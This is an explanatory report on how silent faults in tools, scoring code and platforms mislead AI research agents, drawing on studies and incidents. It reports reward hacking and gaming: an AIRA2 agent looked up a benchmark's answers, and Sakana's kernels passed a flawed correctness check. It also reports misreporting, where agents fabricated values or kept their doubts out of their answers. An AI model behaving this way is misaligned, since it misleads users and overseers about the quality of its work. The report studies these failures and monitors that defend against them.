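On Google's TPU chips, a compiler bug sometimes caused a shortcut for listing the most probable tokens to leave out the most probable one. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a 95% probability of being the next word. If "Paris" is missing from the list, the sampling code has to pick a word the model considered unlikely. The sentence then continues with a wrong word, and no error message appears.

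An earlier problem had hidden this bug. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, which controls the randomness of the choice, was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround. The cause turned out to be a mismatch in precision. The model calculated its probabilities in the 16-bit BF16 format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

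The engineers believed they had fixed this cause, so they removed the workaround when they rewrote the sampling code on 26 August 2025. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k. As with BLAST, where the documented cut-off seemed to explain users' complaints, a known problem had drawn attention away from an unknown one.

The new bug was very hard to reproduce. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic withdrew the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also withdrew the change for Claude Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there.

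Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements did not reveal it. One reason, according to McAllister, is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A test that grades only the final answer can't detect a wrong word that the model later corrects. Someone who judges a research agent by its finished report could miss faults for the same reason.

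Two unrelated faults made the diagnosis harder. One sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and in its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025). The other sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Complaints therefore described different symptoms on different platforms and looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred.

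Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, moved more operations to 32-bit precision and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also began running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because tests on a separate copy can't detect faults in how real requests are routed. An agent running on one of the affected models could hardly have found the bug itself, because it received the word that the sampling code had chosen but not the probabilities behind it.

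### Gaps in wrappers and databases

Where a person would use a scientific database's website, an agent usually sends requests through a wrapper to the database's API (the interface for other programs), and information can go missing at each step.

Singh and colleagues looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a large collection of scientific tools for AI agents. They identify seven places where failures can arise. The examples in the table come from their audit, except the one under agent usability, which comes from user reports they cite.

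| Place | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool limitation | The database itself is wrong or unclear | AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, lists a genome database as a habitat |
| API gap | The website has a function that the API lacks | The tools for mapping data onto KEGG's biological pathways work only on the website |
| Partial API gap | The API returns only part of what the website shows | BiGG Models leaves the organism blank for one metabolic model, though its website names it |
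| Wrapper gap | The API has a function that no wrapper offers | No wrapper returns AMPSphere's overall statistics |
| Partial wrapper gap | The wrapper drops part of the API's reply | The ClinVar wrapper omits a field that affects how to read the records |
| Agent usability gap | The output is sound, but the agent can't use it | A reply is too long for the model to take in |
| Agent interpretation gap | The agent misreads sound output | An agent takes a statistical score for a general confidence rating |

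The ClinVar fault is perhaps the easiest to overlook. ClinVar collects laboratories' judgements on whether a genetic variant causes disease and combines them into an overall classification. The API marks which submissions count towards that classification, but the wrapper omits the mark. The agent receives a list that shows no sign of a fault, and it cannot tell which submissions contributed.

In the last row, the wrapper returned everything that the agent needed. ChIP-Atlas, which collects data on where proteins bind to DNA, calculates its score as

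score = −10 × log₁₀(q),

where q is a measure of statistical significance that becomes smaller as the evidence gets stronger. A score of 50 means q = 0.00001, and a score of 10 means q = 0.1, which most researchers would consider weak. An agent that reads the scores as confidence on some general scale can easily misjudge both.

The audit confirmed 91 failures in 15 biology tools. Of these, 52 were in APIs, 25 were in wrappers, and most of the rest were in the databases themselves or in the agent's interpretation. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences, followed by faulty searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. The audit confirmed no usability gaps, but it used simple requests. Longer tasks that combine several tools may well produce some.

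These numbers don't show how common silent faults are, because the test cases targeted suspected failures. The auditors first drew 63 tools at random, then chose 15 whose documentation already pointed to possible failures. A second AI agent had read manuals, release notes and bug reports, looked for contradictions, and proposed failures to test. Two of the auditors repeated the tests by hand. Of the 198 test cases, 91 confirmed a failure, so about 46% of the suspicions proved correct. Elsewhere the paper describes the 15 tools as randomly selected, but the test cases would still have been chosen because a failure was suspected.

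Some of the 91 are also milder than the word "failure" suggests. If an API lacks a function, an agent can report that it couldn't do the task. The gap becomes a silent fault only when the agent does something else and presents the result as what the user asked for. The boundaries between the categories are also loose. For example, the audit classifies KEGG's missing tools for assigning functions to gene sequences as a wrapper gap, though it describes the API as lacking them too.

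The more robust result is that most of the failures were upstream of the agent, in replies that were valid but incomplete. A more capable model might read the ChIP-Atlas score correctly, but it can't read a field that the wrapper has removed. It could perhaps request the data directly from the API.

The software around an agent's model can lose information too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes, all resolved by 20 April 2026. One was a caching change, meant to improve efficiency, that dropped the model's earlier reasoning. The other two altered the default amount of reasoning and the standing instructions. Customers using the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the faults were in the software around the model.

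### Errors in the code that keeps score

Faults in scoring code differ from the others in that an agent that tries to raise its score will tend to find them. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on agents that do machine-learning research, describes a case in which a few lines of code were enough.

An agent was working on a competition in which entrants predict people's preferences between two chatbots' answers. There are three possible outcomes: the first chatbot wins, the second wins, or they tie. The competition uses log-loss, which penalises a model for giving the true outcome a low probability:

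log-loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ),

where N is the number of cases and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred in case i. Lower is better. A perfect score of 0 requires the model to be completely certain and right every time, which is practically impossible when the task is to predict human taste.

The agent wrote its own code to calculate the score. These are the lines that matter, slightly shortened:

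```python
cols = ["winner_model_a", "winner_model_b", "winner_tie"]
train_labels = train_df[cols].idxmax(axis=1).values
loss = log_loss(train_labels[val_idx], val_pred, labels=[0, 1, 2])
```

The second line finds the true outcome for each case. It returns column names, such as "winner_model_b", but the agent assumed it would return the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The third line sets up the scoring function for numbers. The function can't match any name to a number, so it adds up no penalties and returns 0.0.

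The faulty log-loss function returns 0.0 for any predictions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues show this with three cases in which the model always gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The model gave the true outcome a probability of 0.3 each time, so the log-loss should be −ln(0.3), or about 1.20, but the function returned 0.0.

The search that directed the agent's work mistook this for the best solution so far, although the underlying model was unremarkable. Since no valid solution can beat a perfect score, the faulty one would have stayed ranked first indefinitely. A bug that makes a good solution look bad does less harm, because the search loses that solution and moves on.

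No intention to cheat is necessary. A measured score is the true quality of a solution plus whatever error the scoring code adds. Picking the highest score favours high quality, but it also favours large errors in the solution's favour. The more solutions an agent tries, the likelier it is to hit on one with such an error. If each attempt has a chance p of triggering the fault, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

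1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of hitting the fault, a person who tries ten solutions has a 1% chance of hitting it at least once. An agent that makes 220 attempts, about as many as Amazon's agents made in twelve weeks, has a 20% chance, and one that makes 1,000 has a 63% chance.

Many research agents also build new solutions out of old ones. Meta's AIRA2 system ranks its solutions and is more likely to start the next attempt from a high-ranked one. When the setting that controls greediness is 1, the best of ten solutions has an 18% chance of selection and the worst about 2%. If the best one ranks first because of a scoring fault, solutions built from it may also contain the code that triggers the fault.

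AIRA2's main defence is to take scoring away from the agents. Before the search begins, the system sets aside 20% of the labelled data, half for scoring solutions during the search and half for choosing the final one. Agents never see the correct answers for either half, and a separate program calculates the scores. This would have prevented the log-loss error, because the search would not have relied on the agent's own scoring code. But if the shared scoring program had a fault, the search would still favour solutions whose scores the fault inflated.

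Hiding the answers also doesn't help if the agent can find them elsewhere. On a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but when Meta's researchers read the code, they had concerns about five of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data from the internet, built a table of the correct answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. The scoring code worked correctly, but the score no longer measured what it was supposed to.

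In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI publicly ran into a similar problem after announcing the AI CUDA Engineer. In this system, language models write and improve kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. Sakana reported that the kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. The evaluation code was supposed to check that each kernel gave the same output as PyTorch and to measure how long the kernel took.

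Outside programmers soon tried the published kernels. One with a reported speed-up of about 150 times turned out to be roughly three times slower than PyTorch. It seems to have passed the correctness check by reusing memory that still held PyTorch's correct answer, so the evaluation code compared that answer with itself. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let a number of kernels avoid this check, and began revising its results.

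This flaw was especially likely to be exploited because the score rewarded speed, and a kernel runs faster if it skips part of the calculation. Once skipping work no longer counted as an error, the least complete kernels could get the best scores. A search for speed would favor them even if the models that wrote the kernels had no information about the flaw.

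## Do AI agents notice when a tool returns a wrong result?

Agents often accept a wrong result from a tool, even when they can work out the right one without it. Researchers measure this by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a tool and recording what the agent does with the output. Because they know which outputs are wrong, they can count how often the agent accepts a wrong one. They can't get this count from naturally occurring faults, because it would leave out the faults nobody noticed.

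### The broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested five language models on 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's answer attached. The researchers falsified the answers by changing a digit (25 becomes 21), adding or removing digits (25 becomes 205), or flipping the sign (25 becomes −25). With these false answers, the models' accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

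A short warning helped the weaker models a lot. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when the prompt included a statement that the tool can be wrong and an instruction to verify its output. GPT-4's accuracy rose three points from 86%.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly without any warning, and the larger models spotted most errors even in problems they couldn't solve. Errors that changed many characters were the easiest to spot, while numerical size mattered much less. When the correct answer was above a million, all five models caught far fewer errors.

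These models received one output and could not call the calculator again. Later tests use agents that choose their own tool calls and can gather more evidence.

### How often agents adopt wrong output

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that reads documents for the first. They let each tool run normally and then altered the part of its output that mattered for the answer. They report two measures:

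- The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer uses the wrong content, out of all runs in which a tool returned that content.
- The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model gets right without the tool, in at least two of three attempts.

The override rate is more telling, because an agent that can't answer a question alone has little choice but to trust its tool.

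The code executor is the closest of the three to a research agent's everyday tools. The agent had to evaluate a single expression, such as a product or a logarithm, to three decimal places. Its program ran correctly, but every number that the program printed came back multiplied or divided by

r = 1 + p/100,

where p lay between 1 and 100. In half of the problems the sign changed too. If the correct answer was 50 and p was 20, the agent saw 60 or 41.667, or one of these with a minus sign.

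| Tool | Task | Wrong output | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Answer 418 factual questions | A plausible wrong answer, such as a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summarise papers and novels | One main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Solve 300 arithmetic problems | Numbers off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |

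Results varied widely between models. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer 30B adopted the wrong number in 4.9% of runs and GPT-5.4-nano in 60.4%. The four GPT models could solve 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, but when the executor's output contradicted them, they gave up a correct answer 49% to 60% of the time.

Agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that had the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.1% of wrong logarithms. A wrong logarithm with a plausible sign is much more like a real software fault than a sum with a stray minus sign, so the overall average of 35.5% may understate how often agents would adopt wrong results from real faults.

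Trusting a code executor is usually sensible, and the prompt told the agents to use it. A fresh search result should also often outweigh what a model learned in training, but the override rate for search stayed above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

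The fault was persistent because r stayed the same for each problem, however often the agent called the executor. Running the program again would have returned the same wrong number. Two differently written programs would also have agreed, because the executor scaled both outputs by the same factor. The agent could have exposed the fault immediately by running a program whose correct output it already knew. With p at 20, the executor returns 1.2 or 0.833 for a program that prints 1, possibly with a minus sign.

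The agents seem to give special weight to output from their own tool calls. When Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same wrong numbers as if the user had supplied them, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The conditions differed in other ways, since the models in the second had no executor and had to do the arithmetic themselves, but the result still shows that these models could reject most of the wrong numbers.

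### Doubts that never reach the user

Some agents note doubts about an output in their reasoning and then report it anyway. Two of the Qwen models expose their full reasoning, so Yang and colleagues could read what came before each wrong answer. In code executor runs where the smaller model adopted the wrong number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%, but none of its 355 final answers included a warning to the user. The larger model's reasoning contained the correct value in 64.2% of such runs, and 12 of its 173 answers included a warning.

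The first of these figures probably overstates the doubt, because a "conflict" could be a remark about rounding or formatting. The correct value is stronger evidence of doubt. The GPT and Gemini models expose only summaries of their reasoning, and many runs had no summary, so nobody can tell whether these models had similar doubts. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted wrong output from search or the executor included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, which often warned users about search results, the figure is 1.5%.

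In three of the models, a simple classifier that reads internal activations could also tell correct executor output from altered output almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that separates the two. This generally lowered adoption, but at the strongest setting all three models also became less accurate when the output was correct.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking sites and similar environments, and one tool call in each run went wrong. When the tool returned an error message, the agent treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a well-formed wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, the agent did so in 58.8% of trials.

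Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 points. The measure can also undercount, because an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it in writing counts as not noticing.

In these tasks, missing a wrong value did little visible harm. After a silent corruption, 60.4% of runs left the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% agreement between pairs of fault-free runs. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads changes its report, not its actions. Such errors still matter for a research agent because the report is what it is meant to produce.

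*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found that agents recovered even more often. The experiment took question-answering runs that had succeeded, replaced one crucial tool output with a wrong one, and let the agent continue with correctly working tools. In 87.5% of the judged runs the agent still reached the correct answer, but in 54.8% it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and wrong.

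These results are more encouraging than those of Yang and colleagues, probably because the fault occurred only once and later calls supplied good evidence. But if an agent works around a faulty tool without mentioning it, nobody repairs the tool, and the next task may have no second source to check it against.

### Partial data and refusals

Kaynar and colleagues report that the kind of fault matters more than the choice of model. Their test environment sets how each fault responds to a retry. They tested four models on 30 short tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, with 2,100 runs that included a planned fault. The agents gave a correct answer in 45.6% of these runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and "fabricated" an answer in 17.3%.

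Fabrication here means stating any wrong or unsupported value as fact, even one the agent calculated honestly from incomplete data. In one run, a tool's truncated reply contained only half of a table's rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the real total was $48,750.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
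| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The figure for truncated data is probably too low, because it includes runs in which the fault never occurred or had nothing to cut off.

A follow-up experiment kept the point of failure the same and changed only the tool's reply. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply held misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it stated that the data were unavailable. Unlike a reply with no usable data, a partial table lets an agent continue without addressing the failure.

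Better models helped, though not reliably. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of runs overall, but in 27.2% of runs with truncated data. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios and found a similar pattern. All five did worst when tool replies were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or silently empty. The best set-up passed 29 of 40 such scenarios, and the weakest passed 13. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote these scenarios themselves and advise treating the result as a hypothesis.

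### Does it help to tell agents to check?

The obvious remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Four of the studies tried one, with very mixed results.

| Instruction | Tested on | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool can be wrong; verify its output | GPT-3.5 (Sun and colleagues) | Correct answers with a broken calculator | 46% | 81% |
| Verify conflicting output with more tool calls | Six models, code executor (Yang and colleagues) | Adoption of wrong numbers | 40.2% | 30.4% |
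| The same | Six models, web search (Yang and colleagues) | Adoption of wrong answers | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| Report unavailable data and never invent values | Four models, truncated data (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabricated answers | 38% | 40% |
| Check after every call that the result is as expected | Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 (Kraishan) | Wrong values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |

Kraishan suggests that the warning worked so well in 2024 because the earlier models had a single output to judge, and that the check after every call had no effect because an agent has to spot the anomaly in the middle of a task while following a plan. The instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, mostly where the tool returned an explicit error. It couldn't help with truncated data, because the agent didn't know that anything was missing.

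The benefit also depends on the model. The instruction to verify cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong executor output by 29 points but made no difference to Gemma 4 31B. Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt telling agents to compare tool output with what they already knew. For web search and the sub-agent, this prompt reduced adoption more than the instruction to verify did. But it also made agents doubt working tools, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The instruction to verify had almost no such effect, so it seems the better default, though most of the problem remains.

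Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. But someone has to know that a source is unreliable to label it, and with a silent fault usually nobody does. Several standard methods of further training had small or inconsistent effects, and some increased adoption.

Studies disagree on whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Yang's experiments, the thinking versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible but wrong outputs than the ordinary versions. But when Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often but did not recover more often. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure,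 since a reasoning model can notice a problem in its hidden reasoning and leave it out of the message that Kraishan scored.

### Checking answers with code

Kaynar and colleagues also tried a second model as a monitor. An early version judged only whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The monitor had no oracle to check answers against, so it was guessing whether they were correct, much as the agent had.

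Their improved version leaves most of the judgement to code. Before the agent can submit an answer, the answer passes through a cascade of checks:

1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
2. Code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
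3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result, and code checks again.
4. In the remaining cases, a language model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

Recalculation comes first because the second check alone would reject a correct total that doesn't appear in any single tool output. After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its answer once, which limits the harm if the rejection was mistaken.

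With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The cascade doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error had appeared, it also reviewed the agent's work after each step and sent advice. This took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. A version without the final judgement by a language model reduced fabrication to 13.4%.

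The monitor helped least on truncated data, where agents needed it most. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the language model's final check it didn't fall at all. The cascade can't tell whether a tool returned the right thing, because it only tests whether the answer follows from what the tool returned. In the revenue example, the code would add up the same half of the table, get $32,000 and approve the answer. The step-by-step reviews didn't help either, because they began only after a visible error, and truncation doesn't produce one.

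### When a second attempt helps

An agent could also redo the work. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests this with ToxicBench, a set of small data-analysis tasks in which the source tables stay correct but the tool's output is altered before it reaches the agent. In a typical task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the altered output attaches that amount to Store A. The agent can catch the error by looking up the original row, but not by checking whether $450,000 is a reasonable figure.

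In the main experiment, only the first relevant tool output was wrong. On 118 tasks, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right answer 89% of the time with a single attempt. When they made a second attempt from scratch and its answer replaced the first, they were right 100% of the time, but this took about twice as long as a single attempt. When they were instead given the first answer and told to verify it, they were right 90% of the time, or 97% with a detailed checklist. Repeating the task therefore worked at least as well as explicit checking.

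Tao and Yin suggest, as one possible explanation, that the second attempt may have succeeded because the fault had gone by then. In a smaller, separate experiment on three public tables, they controlled what the agent saw the second time to test how much the later evidence matters. With correct evidence, a fresh attempt succeeded in 48 of 48 cases and a review of the first attempt in 47 of 48. When the tool again returned wrong values for everything the answer depended on, both methods succeeded in 0 of 48.

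They also ran 1,572 trials in which each relevant output had a 25% to 100% chance of being wrong. In 101 of these, the agent checked by obtaining fresh evidence after the first wrong output, but still adopted a wrong answer. Every check also returned wrong evidence in 78 of those 101 trials, so not all of these errors can fairly be blamed on stubbornness. In the other 23, at least one check came back unaltered, but the automatic scoring could find the correct answer in only one of them.

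*SSCBench* (2026) describes a general weakness of fault-injection tests. Two agents can meet the same fault and give the same wrong answer, even though only one of them had evidence against that answer. A score based only on final answers would be the same for both.

Most of the software faults in the previous sections resemble the case in which agents scored 0 out of 48. A library bug, a compiler bug or a field missing from a wrapper will usually affect a retry exactly as it affected the first attempt. To find such a fault, an agent needs independent evidence, such as the raw rows of a table or an input with a known answer.

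Mazumder and Lia saw the same limit when they added automatic retries to their weakest agent. It had passed 3 of 10 timeout scenarios and now passed all 10, but it still passed only 3 or 4 of 10 scenarios with out-of-date data, whichever remedy they tried.

### Silent errors in astrophysics

All these experiments used planted faults. *Plausible but Wrong* examines errors that arose on their own when CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, worked on 18 astrophysics tasks. Most of the faults were in code the agent had just written or in how it used a tool, rather than in the tools themselves.

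Fourteen of the tasks required CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the oldest light in the universe. The scoring compared the agent's settings and output curve with a reference solution. Agents averaged 0.85 out of 1 with access to CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. In about 47% of the runs without documentation, the settings were mostly right and the code ran, but the curve was wrong.

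Even with the documentation, the agent failed silently on two tasks. In one, most runs left out a single option, which made the output wrong by a factor of about 100,000. An astrophysicist would probably notice this immediately, but the agent evidently had no expected value to compare the output with.

The other four tasks were closer to real research, and the agent had up to five attempts at each. In one task, it made five estimates of the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. They ranged from about 10¹⁰ to 10¹²·⁹ times the mass of the Sun, a factor of roughly 800, and none agreed with the published value. Three runs also gave physically unreasonable values for how concentrated the dark matter is. The agent did not flag any of these results as doubtful. The problem would have been obvious to anyone comparing the five estimates, but the agent had only one estimate to look at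 in each run.

Another task was to estimate the universe's expansion rate and its share of dark energy by fitting supernova data. The agent got the dark energy share right. It also reported its estimate of the expansion rate as a measurement, but according to the paper, these data alone can't determine that rate, and the estimate merely reflected the range of values the agent had allowed beforehand. The paper also criticises the agent for including the expansion rate in the fit at all, which seems unfair because the prompt in the paper's appendix asks for it. The better criticism is that the agent didn't warn the user that the data couldn't determine the rate.

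This is a small case study of one system. The 14 CAMB tasks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would very likely make fewer of these mistakes. The study supports the fault-injection results mainly by showing that agents also overlook errors that nobody planted.

### What is known about frontier models

Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models and short tasks. Tao and Yin's numerical tables had 4 to 12 rows, and Kraishan stopped each run after 15 tool calls. A research agent may run for days and pass one result through hundreds of steps, which gives it more chances to notice that two results conflict, but also more chances to build on a wrong one. Yang and colleagues tested a two-step case, in which agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Six models solved over 98% of the tasks with correct tools, but only 20% to 26% when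 both tools returned wrong output.

Stronger models seem to cope better with wrong results. On the 34 numerical tasks that Tao and Yin gave to several models, GPT-5.4-mini answered 32% to 62% correctly when the tool output was wrong, depending on the software that ran the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 68% to 85% correctly with the same software. Both models were nearly perfect when the output was correct.

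The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave 90 of their search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the wrong answer about half the time (49% to 59%). On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases. The 14 smaller models did worse on the full set of questions, averaging 68% and 56% on the same two measures. The frontier models' rates are very uncertain because the sample is small. For Sonnet 5, the plausible range for the switching rate is 14% to 55%.

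These four are no longer the newest models either. Kaynar and colleagues already had access to Claude Opus 5.5 but used it only to grade the other models' answers. The frontier test was also limited to web search, and how well a model rejects wrong results from one tool does not reliably predict how well it rejects them from another. Muse Glimmer almost never accepted a wrong number from the code executor but adopted 68% of the plausible wrong answers it found through search.

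## What can an agent learn by running the same work again, or on another platform?

A rerun can expose a fault only if something relevant has changed since the first run. On the same machine, little changes except the timing, the order in which parallel processes finish, and perhaps which core does the work. On another machine of the same type, the physical chip changes too. On another platform, meaning a different operating system, library version or type of chip, much of the software beneath the agent's own code also changes.

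The table shows how likely each kind of rerun is to give a different result if the first one was wrong.

| Fault | Same machine | Another machine of the same type | Another platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes write to one file in an unlucky order | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| A defective core | Only if the job moves to another core | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| A script relies on the order in which the system lists files | Rare | Possible | Likely |
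| A bug in one version of a library or compiler | No | No | Only if the other version lacks the bug |
| A wrong formula, or a database that caps its replies | No | No | No |

Reruns detect rare transient faults very well. Suppose a fault spoils one run in a hundred, independently. If the first result is wrong, there is a 99% chance that the second is right and the two disagree, and a third run will probably show which was wrong. If the fault is persistent, the second run takes just as many resources and reveals nothing, as Tao and Yin's experiments showed.

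### A chemistry script that relied on file order

In 2019, chemists at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa were preparing to publish the structures of several compounds from cyanobacteria. They had used the "Willoughby-Hoye" scripts, Python programs from a widely cited 2014 guide. Yuheng Luo, a graduate student, tried to verify the group's calculations and found that they gave different answers on Mac, Windows and Linux computers, according to the University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019).

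The scripts process calculations for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which shows how atoms in a molecule respond to a magnetic field. Each signal's position, called the chemical shift, is measured in parts per million (ppm). Chemists calculate the shifts a proposed structure should produce and compare them with the measured ones.

A flexible molecule switches between several shapes, each with its own shifts. The script averages over the shapes and gives each one a weight that depends on its energy:

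wᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/RT) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/RT),

where Eᵢ is the free energy of shape i above the lowest one, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Low-energy shapes are more common, so they count for more.

The energies and the shifts were in separate files. The script listed the files and paired them by position, the first energy file with the first shift file and so on. This works only if both kinds are listed in the same order.

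Suppose a molecule has two shapes with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and shifts of 100 and 110 ppm:

- With the right pairs, the average is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 110 = 103.
- With the pairs swapped, it is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 110 = 107.

The wrong answer is still an average of real shifts, so it stays between 100 and 110 and never looks absurd. If the two shapes were equally common, the swap would not change the answer, so even a rerun on the right platform would not have revealed the fault.

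Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected* gives the value that each system produced for the Hawaiian team:

| System | Calculated shift (ppm) |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 (Linux) | 172.4 |

An error of less than 1 ppm is small, but Chemistry World notes that the script can mismatch any two shapes, so other molecules could have much larger errors. More than 150 papers had cited the 2014 guide, though not all of them used the script. Chemists rarely state their operating system, so readers usually can't tell which results are affected.

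The order in which files are listed depends on the file system, the software that organises a disk. FrantzDale (2018) had already reported that one Mac listed a folder's files in order on a USB stick but out of order once the folder was copied to the internal disk. Apple replaced its standard file system between Mavericks and Mojave, which probably explains why the two versions of macOS gave different results. A rerun from another drive on the same computer might therefore have exposed the fault, while a rerun on a second, identically configured computer might not have.

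Luo and Rui Sun, a chemistry professor, fixed the script by adding a line that sorts the list. The corrected code, *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019), also includes a check they added, which compares the shape numbers in each pair of file names and stops with an error message if they differ. This catches a case that sorting alone would miss, in which one file is absent and every later file moves up a place.

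The documentation for Python's *glob*, the function the script used to list files, now warns that the paths come in no particular order. In *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant proposed making the function always sort, and measured a worst-case slowdown of about 4%. The developers closed the proposal without adopting it. Some feared it would encourage programmers to rely on sorted lists, even from other functions that don't sort. Another idea was to reverse the list at random, so that any script relying on the order would soon misbehave on its author's computer. An agent could look for this fault without a second platform by using an existing file system, made for testing, that shuffles its listings.

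### Brain scans on different computers

The chemistry script had a definite bug, but brain imaging results change with the operating system even when no one has made an obvious mistake.

In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version* (2012), Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues processed the same 30 brain scans with three versions of FreeSurfer, a program that measures the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They used five Macs and a Hewlett-Packard workstation that ran Linux. One Mac could start under either of two operating systems, so they could change the system and keep the hardware the same.

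| What changed | Mean difference in volume | Mean difference in thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same workstation, second run) | 0 | 0 |
| The Mac, with the same operating system | 0 | 0 |
| Mac OS X 10.5 to 10.6 | 3.3–4.1% | 1.4–1.6% |
| Mac to HP | 3.4–4.3% | 1.5–1.6% |
| FreeSurfer 4.3.1 to 4.5.0 | 3.1–3.3% | 1.1% |
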